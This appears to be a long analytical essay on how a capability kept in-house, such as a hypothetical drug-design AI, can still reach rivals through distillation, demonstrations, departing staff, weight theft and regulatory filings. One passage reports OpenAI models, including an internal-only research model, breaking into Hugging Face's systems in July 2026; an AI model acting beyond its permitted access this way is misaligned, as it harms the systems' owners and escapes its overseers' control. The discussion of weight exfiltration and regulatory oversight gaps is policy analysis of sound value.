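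There is also evidence that training on solutions written backwards from a known answer can harm a student model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had a model write solutions to 935 maths problems in two ways, once seeing only the problem and once also seeing the correct answer and an instruction to reach it. They kept only the solutions that ended correctly and trained a copy of the same student on each set. The student trained on the backward solutions scored 78.9% on competition maths, against 95.1% for the other, and was 27 points behind on olympiad problems. Solutions that start from the answer tend to justify it instead of searching for it, and the student learned to do the same. Instructing the model to derive the result first removed most of the harm.

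Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, built software that reconstructs reasoning from the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other closed models. They also tried three published methods for extracting the hidden reasoning directly, and none recovered any from Sonnet. But they tested the software on a single maths question and did not train a student model at scale, so the paper is evidence that reconstructed reasoning is easy to produce, but not that a student model can learn from it.

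No student model in these experiments equaled its teacher. The experiments used small students and at most 25,000 queries, far fewer than the millions Anthropic alleges, so a well-funded competitor could presumably do better. However, the questions had checkable answers and covered subjects that open models already handle well, which makes learning easier than it would be in drug design.

### Published research that became training data

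Scientists sometimes train successful models on collections of finished research results. ChEMBL, a public database run by the European Bioinformatics Institute, holds more than two million compounds and about 20 million measurements of what they do, mostly taken from published medicinal chemistry papers. In 2017, researchers at AstraZeneca trained a neural network called REINVENT on about 1.5 million structures from ChEMBL. It learned to generate new molecules, nearly all of them chemically valid, and the researchers then steered it towards molecules with the properties they wanted.

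ChEMBL is useful partly because each entry records which protein a laboratory tested a compound against, as well as how strongly the compound acted. Many entries cover weak or inactive compounds, and the collection draws on decades of work by thousands of laboratories. A network trained on it can learn what drug-like molecules look like and which of them tend to act on a given protein. It does not learn how a good research team decides which protein to pursue, because that decision came before the measurements and the papers reporting them seldom explain it fully.

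AlphaFold's predicted structures come closer to ordinary distillation. AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute began publishing its predictions in 2021 and by 2022 had released more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein that scientists had catalogued. Each entry pairs the model's input (the sequence) with its output (the predicted shape).

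A model's outputs can be very effective training data. DeepMind had an early version of AlphaFold 2 predict about 350,000 structures and used them to train the final version, which made it more accurate. In 2022, researchers at Meta used AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of 12 million proteins and trained a model on them to find a sequence that folds into a given shape, which AlphaFold could not do. Their model recovered 51% of the original amino acids, almost ten percentage points more than earlier methods. They had too few laboratory structures to do this without the predictions.

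A company that wants to keep its capability to itself should be wary of selling databases. If Tarnwell's system could predict whether a molecule is toxic and the company sold a catalogue of ten million predictions, a customer could train a competing predictor on those outputs alone. Tarnwell's contract could forbid this, but the company would have to detect the breach, and the terms would not bind someone who got the catalogue from a careless customer.

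### A few dozen drugs a year

A rival would have few examples to train on, because Tarnwell sells drugs rather than catalogues. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2024 from all companies together, so 40 a year from Tarnwell alone would be an extraordinary success. At that rate, a rival would wait 31 years for the 1,250 examples in the smallest of the November experiments, by which time Tarnwell's first system would be long obsolete. It would wait 125 years for 5,000 examples and 250 years for the 10,000 replies that cost $173.28.

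The rival's system would also learn less from each example. The rival can find out the molecule, the disease and the target, but not the brief that Tarnwell's scientists gave the system, which might have told it to avoid a certain side effect, a competitor's patent or an ingredient that was hard to buy. Without knowing those constraints, the rival may train its system to answer a different question from the one Tarnwell asked.

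The drugs on sale are also all successes. Suppose Tarnwell's system proposes 1,000 molecules for every one that reaches pharmacies. A rival's system trained only on the drugs that reach pharmacies would have no examples of what to avoid. It could learn what approved drugs have in common, but the rival can already study that in the drugs other companies have sold over the past century, and Tarnwell's forty would add little.

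Maths answers that show their working are better training material than a finished drug. The visible replies in the 2026 experiments often contained several lines of explanation, which probably helps to explain why a small student model learned something from Luna's replies alone, while similar students learned almost nothing from the bare final answers in the trace-rewriting study. A drug molecule is more like a bare answer. A rival could have a model invent reasoning that leads to the molecule, as researchers did with maths problems. But a correct maths derivation is useful for training whoever wrote it, whereas many different lines of reasoning could lead to the same molecule, and the rival would need laboratory work to find out whether any of them holds up. Lee and colleagues found that backward reasoning did the most damage on the hardest problems, and drug discovery is harder than any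 of those. None of the 2026 experiments tested this on drugs, so the argument rests on analogy.

The rival would get more from Tarnwell's patents than from the drugs themselves. A drug patent can list dozens or even hundreds of related compounds, often with measurements of how strongly each one acts. If Tarnwell published 200 compounds for each of 40 drugs a year, the rival would collect 8,000 data points a year, as many as some of the experiments used. The data would include weak compounds as well as strong ones, but they would cluster around 40 starting points, and each cluster would appear only after Tarnwell had chosen the target. They could help the rival with fast following and with predictions for similar proteins, but would help much less with choosing the next target.

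This argument depends on the kind of artifact. A mathematical proof states its question and gives every step of the answer, so a company that sold thousands of proofs would be publishing good training data. Readable software gives much of the same information, since a function's name, comments and tests often reveal what the programmer wanted. A chip reveals less, but an engineer who took one apart could recover thousands of small blocks of circuitry, each showing how the designer arranged components to do a particular job. A single chip might therefore supply many examples of layout, though it wouldn't show the layouts the designer rejected.

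Tarnwell would also give rivals more training data each time its system improved enough for the company to sell more products. Drugs reach the market slowly because trials take years, but Tarnwell could design industrial enzymes or materials that need far less testing. If it sold 5,000 new enzymes a year, each with a data sheet describing the reaction it speeds up and the temperature it tolerates, a rival could collect as many pairs in a year as the November experiment used, with better coverage than 40 drugs could offer.

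## What rivals learn from seeing that a result is possible

Even if Tarnwell's drugs were useless as training data, rivals would still learn something from their existence. The demonstration effect is the help a rival gets from learning that a result is possible, without learning how the owner reached it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a guide to a set of unsolved maths problems for testing AI, describes the discoveries that AI systems had made by July 2026 as "an existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research.

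This knowledge is valuable because managers abandon projects that look impossible. Suppose a rival sees a 20% chance that any AI system could do what Tarnwell's does. It also believes that, if the task is possible, its own team has a 30% chance of succeeding each year. After n years of failure, the chance that the task is possible has fallen to

P = (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8)

After three years without success, P, the probability that the result is possible, is about 8%. That leaves about a 2% chance of success in the fourth year, and most managers would cancel. If they know that Tarnwell has already done it, P stays at 100% and the fourth year looks as promising as the first. This gives the rival a reason to keep paying its team, even though it has learned no new chemistry.

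A demonstration may also reveal roughly what kind of method worked and how good the owner has become. A rough description of the method saves the rival from trying the alternatives, although nobody knows how much this helps in general. Epoch AI hoped to find out by giving other systems the techniques behind recent discoveries. Knowing how good the owner is helps the rival judge how urgently to respond. Rivals who did not know that an AI system had designed Tarnwell's heart drug would learn none of this from the drug.

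### Ultra and its cover stories

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of the messages that German forces enciphered on Enigma machines. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Using it was risky, because if the Allies kept sinking ships that only a decrypted message could have located, the Germans might realise that someone was reading their messages. To provide another explanation, the British in the Mediterranean often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy before attacking it, so that the crews would blame the aircraft.

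Britain found it hard to hide that it was reading German naval messages. In mid-1941 decrypts revealed the positions of the supply ships that Germany had sent into the Atlantic to support the battleship *Bismarck*. The Admiralty decided to leave two of them alone so that the losses would not look too complete, but British warships came across both by chance, and Germany lost them as well. The German navy investigated and concluded that its ciphers were safe. In February 1942 it nevertheless gave its Atlantic submarines a more complicated Enigma machine, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for most of that year.

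The Germans could have ended Ultra by changing their ciphers, but Tarnwell's rivals cannot stop its system from working, so they would respond by trying to build their own. Tarnwell would also find it harder to deceive them with a cover story, because AI companies in 2026 expect each other's systems to make discoveries. German experts, by contrast, thought that nobody could break Enigma on a large scale, so they readily blamed their losses on spies, radar or bad luck.

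### How o1 led to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI said it hid the full text partly for competitive advantage. But the announcement disclosed that OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and included charts showing that accuracy rose with both more of this training and more time to think. On a qualifying exam for the American maths olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

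Outsiders quickly guessed at the method. Van Doorn (2024) shared the announcement on a forum about computer-checked proofs, in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*. Seven minutes later, Jason Rute wrote that it resembled approaches already used in that field, which combine search with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, with weights that anyone could download, and Moonshot AI announced a comparable model the same day. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

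DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers through longer reasoning, so the demonstration clearly had some influence. But in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning technique it used for R1. Ten weeks is little time to build a reasoning model from nothing, so its researchers were probably already working on something similar. o1 may mainly have given them the confidence to spend heavily on it. Rute's guess was useful but did not explain how to build such a model. DeepSeek tried a search method and reported that it failed, whereas simply rewarding correct answers worked. In a version trained without any examples of reasoning to imitate, the exam score rose from 15.6% to 71%.

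Distillation may also have helped. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of it, but did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers but not its full reasoning, which OpenAI hid. During peer review of the R1 paper at *Nature*, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Other groups then repeated the reinforcement learning on small open models and saw clear gains, which suggests that the method did not depend on o1's answers. Most of the method probably came from earlier research, and o1 gave DeepSeek a result to aim for. Outsiders cannot measure how much distillation contributed.

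Rivals also matched OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where its system reached gold-medal standard. The Decoder reported that OpenAI kept the system's architecture, costs and details of its data secret, although one of its researchers said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train other products. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, too soon to have been a response. About four months later, DeepSeek published an open model that reached gold-medal standard on the same problems.

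### A rumour about a famous problem

In September 2026 a rumour alone prompted a rival's effort. The Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize, asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related equations in a private collaboration. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August.

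According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The rumours and a jump in the performance of an unreleased model inspired them to set the model to work on every open problem in the set. It solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started.

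If the rumours began with Buckmaster and Alpöge, as the timing suggests, they were exaggerated, because the pair had results on several related equations but not on the prize problem. The exaggeration made no difference to OpenAI, which could easily test whether its own model could solve that problem.

OpenAI may have received more than a rumour, though. Buckmaster says OpenAI's team was using a similar approach, and that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer when he asked again whether it had trained on their sessions. The similarity alone proves little, because both efforts could have drawn on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

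The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison also quotes, warned that a mere rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort on a problem before the original researchers have developed their ideas. He feared that people would stop sharing promising directions. A human team would have needed specialists and months of preparation to respond to such a rumour, whereas OpenAI could redirect a general system the same week. If a rival heard that Tarnwell had found a new way to treat heart failure, it might also have candidate molecules within days. But it would then face the same years of clinical trials as Tarnwell, so Tarnwell would keep most of its head start.

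### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open maths problems, all from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error in one manuscript also invalidated two others that depended on it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counts what it contained. The table combines these two sources.

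| | What OpenAI published | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 722 manuscripts, with 63% of the 372 problems presented as fully solved and special cases solved in another 27% | Little, apart from computer-checkable versions of many proofs |
| Method | Prompts and short summaries of the reasoning for ten results | The other prompts, the full reasoning, the model's architecture and its training |
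| Success rate | 372 results from about 4,000 problems attempted | How the same system would do on a rival's choice of problems |
| Level of ability | Average computing per result, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | How well the model does research outside maths |

The release also revealed something about the method that the prompts do not show. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A rival could infer that OpenAI's advantage lay mostly in the model and less in an elaborate arrangement of agents around it, and so put more money into training. The inference does not hold for the most striking result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that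 to mean it needed far more computing.

In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the architecture, the training or the failure rate. He was right about the architecture and training. His complaint about the failure rate is weaker, because OpenAI published statistics on its attempts. OpenAI had been less open in the summer, when it announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that the company gave the cost of each success, under $2,000, but not the number of problems on which it had spent the same money and failed.

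Counting the failures makes the demonstration much more informative. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. Any large AI company can afford to give its own model a similar set of problems, allow three hours for each, and see how far below 9% the model scores. The comparison would be rough, because the rate depends heavily on the choice of problems; an earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45%.

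A machine-checked proof also makes a demonstration more convincing. A rival who reads an unchecked proof of a famous conjecture may need months to decide whether to believe it, but a computer can check a proof written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, says that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn papers did. But according to a passage from the blog that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

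The release gave rivals both a demonstration that the results were possible and a large body of finished research. A reader of the partial Riemann result, for example, learns a new technique as well as the fact that it works. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians would find all sorts of new uses for the ideas in these papers once they understood them.

Six weeks later, rivals had matched OpenAI on its most famous problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The same day, Alpöge published his and Claude's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean. OpenAI's partial result had ruled out exceptions in a quarter of the region where mathematicians had been unable to.

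This does not show that Anthropic's success came from OpenAI's papers. Alpöge had been working with Claude for months, and Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement, so more than one person was working on the problem independently. Two famous results also do not show that a rival's model could have produced the whole October collection.

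### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography from an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and is intended to withstand quantum computers. One paper gives a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. All four include machine-checked proofs. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes the release in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

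The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than expected. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the algorithm does not break the American encryption standards built on lattices. But the panel expects the attack to improve, presumably in part because other researchers now know where to look.

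The papers disclose the results in full and show that an AI system can do original work in a field with few experts, which gives some indication of how capable Anthropic's internal model is. A proof does not show how many other attacks the model tried, what its users asked it or how Anthropic trained it. Four papers are also a much weaker basis for judging a success rate than 372 results from 4,000 attempts. Anthropic had been more open about an earlier project in July, when it used its Mythos Preview model to find cryptographic weaknesses and disclosed some of the prompts and the $100,000 cost.

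In cryptography, an owner may have good reasons to demonstrate a weakness but hide the details. The Record reported in December that unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. British officials say the discoveries are separate from Anthropic's work. Defenders needed the warning, but it also alerted codebreakers that there was something to find.

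### Selling without demonstrating

Tarnwell could try to avoid all this by selling its drugs without mentioning AI. A long run of good drugs would reveal its use of AI, though a few would not, because other companies also have lucky years. Roughly one in ten drug candidates that enter human trials reaches the market. If Tarnwell's candidates were no better than that, it would get four or more approvals from ten candidates about 1.3% of the time, and eight or more about once in 2.7 million tries. Competitors could do the same calculation, because trial registers are public.

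The company could lower its apparent success rate by holding back some good drugs, as the Admiralty tried to spare two ships, but it would lose sales and patients would go without the drugs. Selling through several subsidiaries would be cheaper, but their links to Tarnwell would be hard to hide from suppliers, regulators and investors. A company that used its system to improve its own factories or trade on financial markets would reveal much less, because outsiders could not count its successes.

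Presenting the drugs as the work of human chemists creates legal problems. Tarnwell could lose the patent if it names as inventor a chemist who merely accepted the system's suggestion. If it sells shares, it also cannot mislead investors about where its results come from. Staying silent is safer than lying, but it makes it harder to raise money, because investors cannot be impressed by a breakthrough they have not heard of.

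Staff may not want to stay silent either. Alpöge found his Riemann proof late on Sunday 15 November, a few days before Anthropic's planned initial public offering. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that he messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about "my ability to announce". He published on Friday, the day after the offering. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), he calls the timing "horrible" but adds, "I just could not live if I waited even longer."

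Researchers also lose credit by waiting. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks turning their September proofs into readable papers. When they learned that OpenAI was working on something similar, they published rough versions instead. A drug company's chemists are under less pressure to publish quickly, since a patent application establishes their priority while the work is still secret.

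A company gains less from hiding a result that rivals already believe is possible. Before o1, hiding the fact that long reasoning worked might have delayed competitors considerably. By the end of 2026, rivals already know that AI systems can make discoveries, so Tarnwell could mainly hide how far ahead it is and which problems its system has made easy.

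## How a capability used only in-house can still get out

A rival can learn about Tarnwell's system without buying or examining anything the company sells. Information could leak through staff, files, suppliers or regulators. The Yale managers rated several of these routes as ways to learn about a competitor's new process, again on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Route | Average score for processes | Range of industry averages, leaving out the top and bottom fifths |
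|---|---|---|
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 3.4–5.6 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 3.4–4.7 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 2.7–5.0 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 2.9–4.7 |

The managers rated publications and hiring about as effective as taking the product apart. By their ratings, a company whose products revealed nothing would still be exposed through those routes.

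The scores describe how well a route works for a rival that can use it. Licensing scores highest because the owner explains the process to the licensee. But the owner decides whether to license, and Tarnwell refuses. Tarnwell can also forbid publications, though some good scientists will not work where they cannot publish. It has the least control over conversations and over rivals hiring its staff. Levin and colleagues found that managers who rated publications, conversations or hiring highly usually rated the other two highly as well. A ban on papers may therefore achieve little if staff still meet competitors at conferences and go to work for them.

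### Researchers who change jobs

Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm on Long Island, has kept its method in-house for decades. Its Medallion fund trades on patterns that computers find in market data. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Renaissance did not tell investors how the trading worked. By 2005 it had bought out the last outside investors, and the fund has since traded almost entirely for the firm's own staff.

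In 2003 the researchers Pavel Volfbeyn and Alexander Belopolsky left Renaissance for a competitor, Millennium. Renaissance sued them, accusing them of taking trade secrets, which they denied. According to Zuckerman, Millennium eventually paid Renaissance $20 million and parted with both men.

Outsiders cannot tell how much Millennium learned. But Medallion gained about 80% after fees in 2008, and trading patterns usually stop being profitable once many people trade on them, so the core of the method had apparently not spread. Zuckerman writes that Renaissance let its researchers read the code behind its trading. It relied less on hiding the method from them than on giving them reasons to stay, above all the chance to invest in Medallion. Tarnwell could pay its staff a share of drug profits, though few companies can offer anything as attractive as a stake in Medallion.

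Renaissance had itself gained from people changing jobs. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who later ran the firm together, came in 1993 from IBM, where they had worked on statistical methods for speech recognition and translation. American law generally allows this. Fromer (2019) explains in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas* that an employer can stop a departing employee from using specific secrets but has no claim on general knowledge and skill, even skill learned on the job. One court said that any other rule would make employees "perform a prefrontal lobotomy" on themselves. It is often very hard to tell specific secrets from general knowledge. An engineer who spent five years training Tarnwell's system would know which approaches had failed, and a court might struggle to stop her from using that knowledge.

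### DuPont's white pigment

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in paint, paper and toothpaste. A chemist can easily identify it in paint, but cannot work out from the paint how to design the plant that made the pigment. In the 1940s, DuPont developed a way to make it using chlorine, then spent decades improving the process.

Walter Liew, a consultant in California, sold designs for such a plant to companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker. He had gotten DuPont's information from former employees, including Robert Maegerle, an engineer who had worked there for 35 years. In March 2014 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted both men. The judge sentenced Liew to 15 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $27.8 million. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the trade-secret convictions but reversed two convictions for tampering with witnesses and evidence.

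DuPont's secret process leaked through former employees, not through the pigment itself. Even then, Liew took more than a decade to gather the material, and he needed both the documents and engineers who could interpret them. His customers still had to build a plant from the design and learn to run it.

### Fewer people who know

Fromer argues that three changes in computing are closing off the usual routes by which such knowledge spreads. She says they have made reverse engineering and independent discovery harder and left rivals fewer people to hire for their general skill.

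Cloud computing lets a company run software on its own machines, so customers see only what they type in and what comes back. Customers once received a compiled copy of the program, which a skilled programmer could reverse-engineer. Machine learning makes data the most valuable ingredient, and a company can keep both the data and the trained model to itself. Few rivals can afford to gather similar data. Automation removes the risk that an employee doing the job will leave for a competitor, and even the people who build the machine may not know what it has learned.

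Fromer accepts that some models open to queries could already be copied. Distillation has since made that exception much more important, but Tarnwell's system is not open to queries.

Her third point is the most relevant here. If Tarnwell replaces 300 chemists who design molecules with 30 people who run a system that does it, far fewer people can take the company's methods to a competitor. Fromer cites research by Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort, who found that the first company in a new market stayed ahead for an average of 33 years at the start of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years in its second half. They attributed the drop partly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms. If fewer people have the knowledge, leads might lengthen again.

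In 2019, Fromer described automation as at an early stage. She thought the problem might correct itself, as it had when the computer industry began selling software separately from hardware. One reason was that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were selling access to their AI tools, which gave smaller companies similar abilities. That remedy depends on owners continuing to sell access.

Her argument also works better for the chemists than for the engineers who build the system. Those engineers know how they prepared the data and which training methods worked, so a rival that hired several of them could build a similar system faster. Tarnwell could reduce this risk by having AI do more of the engineering too, until only a handful of people understood the whole system, but it would then depend heavily on those people.

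### When know-how becomes a file

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that Canadian researchers had recently announced. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that nobody had succeeded using written sources alone. Everyone who built a working laser had been in contact with someone who already had one, but contact did not guarantee success. In one case, a laser would not work until its builder shortened an electrical lead whose length he hadn't known was important.

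Collins studied tacit knowledge, the skill people have but can't fully write down. It protects a process, because a thief who copies the manual still lacks the skill. This helps explain why Liew needed DuPont's former engineers as well as its documents.

A trained AI model needs much less of this, because a copy of its weights does what the original does. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Training the largest model had taken about a million hours of chip time, but strangers could now get it by downloading the files. Within days a programmer had one of the smaller models running on a laptop, without having to visit Meta to learn how.

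An insider can also take a company's files. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, pasted confidential information about the company's AI computing systems into a notes program, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. His files described chips and software that a recipient would still have had to build, whereas stolen model weights would be much closer to a finished product.

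Fewer people and copyable weights could make leaks rarer but more complete. Suppose ten people can reach Tarnwell's weights, and each has a 0.5% chance of stealing them in any given year. The chance of at least one theft in ten years is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With five people it falls to about 22%. I invented the percentages to illustrate how this differs from the older kind of leak. A factory might lose several engineers to competitors every year, each taking a small part of the process, and its managers could watch the lead shrink. Tarnwell would probably lose nothing in most years, and then might lose nearly everything in an afternoon.

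The calculation also leaves out hackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the policy research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking a company to steal its weights, many of which do not need an insider.

A company that uses a model only internally can more easily protect its weights by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. A trillion weights stored in eight bits each take up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can send in a little over two hours. If Tarnwell limited those machines to sending out one gigabyte a day, the transfer would take 1,000 days. A chatbot company with millions of users could hardly work within that limit, but a drug company could, because a million proposed molecules at 25 bytes each come to 25 megabytes. The limit wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, and a thief might shorten the transfer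 by compressing the weights first.

Stolen weights also give a rival less than Tarnwell has. The rival would still need computers and a laboratory, and would not automatically get Tarnwell's database of failed molecules, although the weights may already contain much of that information from training. Someone must also make the proposed molecule, test it and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. This takes tacit knowledge, and Collins's study of lasers suggests how hard that can be to learn from a file. The need for tacit knowledge protects Tarnwell less against another drug company, which already employs skilled chemists.

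### What regulators can learn about an internal system

Governments may want to know that Tarnwell's system exists and what it can do, without wanting to use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released model attracts user reports, independent tests and press coverage, which inform regulators whether or not the company cooperates. An internal model attracts none of these unless something goes wrong.

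In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The public learned something about that model's abilities because it had acted outside the company, though no one outside got to use it.

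California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates internal use of AI by companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and how they secure unreleased weights (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has nearly identical rules and also requires developers to register with the state.

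Kwon and Casper consider these the most explicit attempts to cover internal use among the laws and proposals they compared, but they find large gaps. A company must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines that word. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. An internal system can also change a great deal in three months, because no customers depend on it staying the same.

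Another gap is that SB 53 counts theft of weights as a reportable safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a rival stole a company's weights and used them to design drugs, the theft would not meet that condition, so the state might never hear of it. Tarnwell may also fall outside the law, because the law covers general-purpose models and a system that can only design molecules is not one.

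The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" but exempts those developed solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal systems, along with the objections, and finds the research exemption especially complicated. Kwon and Casper think the exemption does not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development, because that research is aimed at a product. The same reasoning would count against exempting Tarnwell, which designs drugs to sell, but the boundary is untested.

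European regulators see little of an internal system even when the Act covers it. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, companies must submit a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model kept in-house, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

### The 2026 proposals

Most American proposals of 2026 concern AI that helps build better AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have developers report to the government every quarter on how far they have automated their AI research, and again whenever something important changes. The reports would be confidential, but the government would publish an annual summary of them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes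 the plan as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's part in developing new models. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* asks Congress to require transparency about the risks of automated AI research, and proposes at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models.

Senators have proposed disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws on the development of AI models. That could suspend the state rules on internal use, depending on how courts read the provision.

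In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead made voluntary commitments to the White House on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky private uses as well as public releases. A rule limited to AI research would still not cover Tarnwell, whose system designs drugs.

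### Telling a regulator and supplying a rival

Companies object that reporting on internal systems would help their competitors. That depends on what they must report and who can read the reports. The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Who receives the information | What it covers for a system kept in-house | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A state office, in confidence | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments | Learn that the system exists and which dangers the company considered |
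| EU Code of Practice | EU regulators | General safety procedures and reports of serious incidents | Learn little unless something had gone wrong |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | A federal body, in confidence | Quarterly filings on automated AI research | Learn how far the company had automated its research |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 | The Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights, on request | Run the system |

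Only the disclosure in the last row would give someone else the capability itself. The government would then have to guard the weights as carefully as their owner does, and every official with access would be another possible source of a leak. The filings in the other rows only describe the system. A rival that obtained one could benefit from the demonstration effect but would still have to build its own system.

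In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine what companies could safely reveal. They want developers to report how capable their internal models are, what they use them for, how they supervise them and who has access. They accept that some of this would help competitors. For instance, if a company reported a sudden rise in the share of its computing that goes to internal models, competitors might learn of a new project long before its release and speed up their own work.

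They propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get general descriptions, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and trusted auditors would get the sensitive figures in confidence. They point out that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used it. Those disclosures showed competitors what level of performance to aim for, even though they didn't have the model.

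An early version of California's SB 53 would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments replaced this with a requirement to send the state confidential summaries. The law also exempts the summaries from public records requests, restricts access to officials who need to see them, and lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

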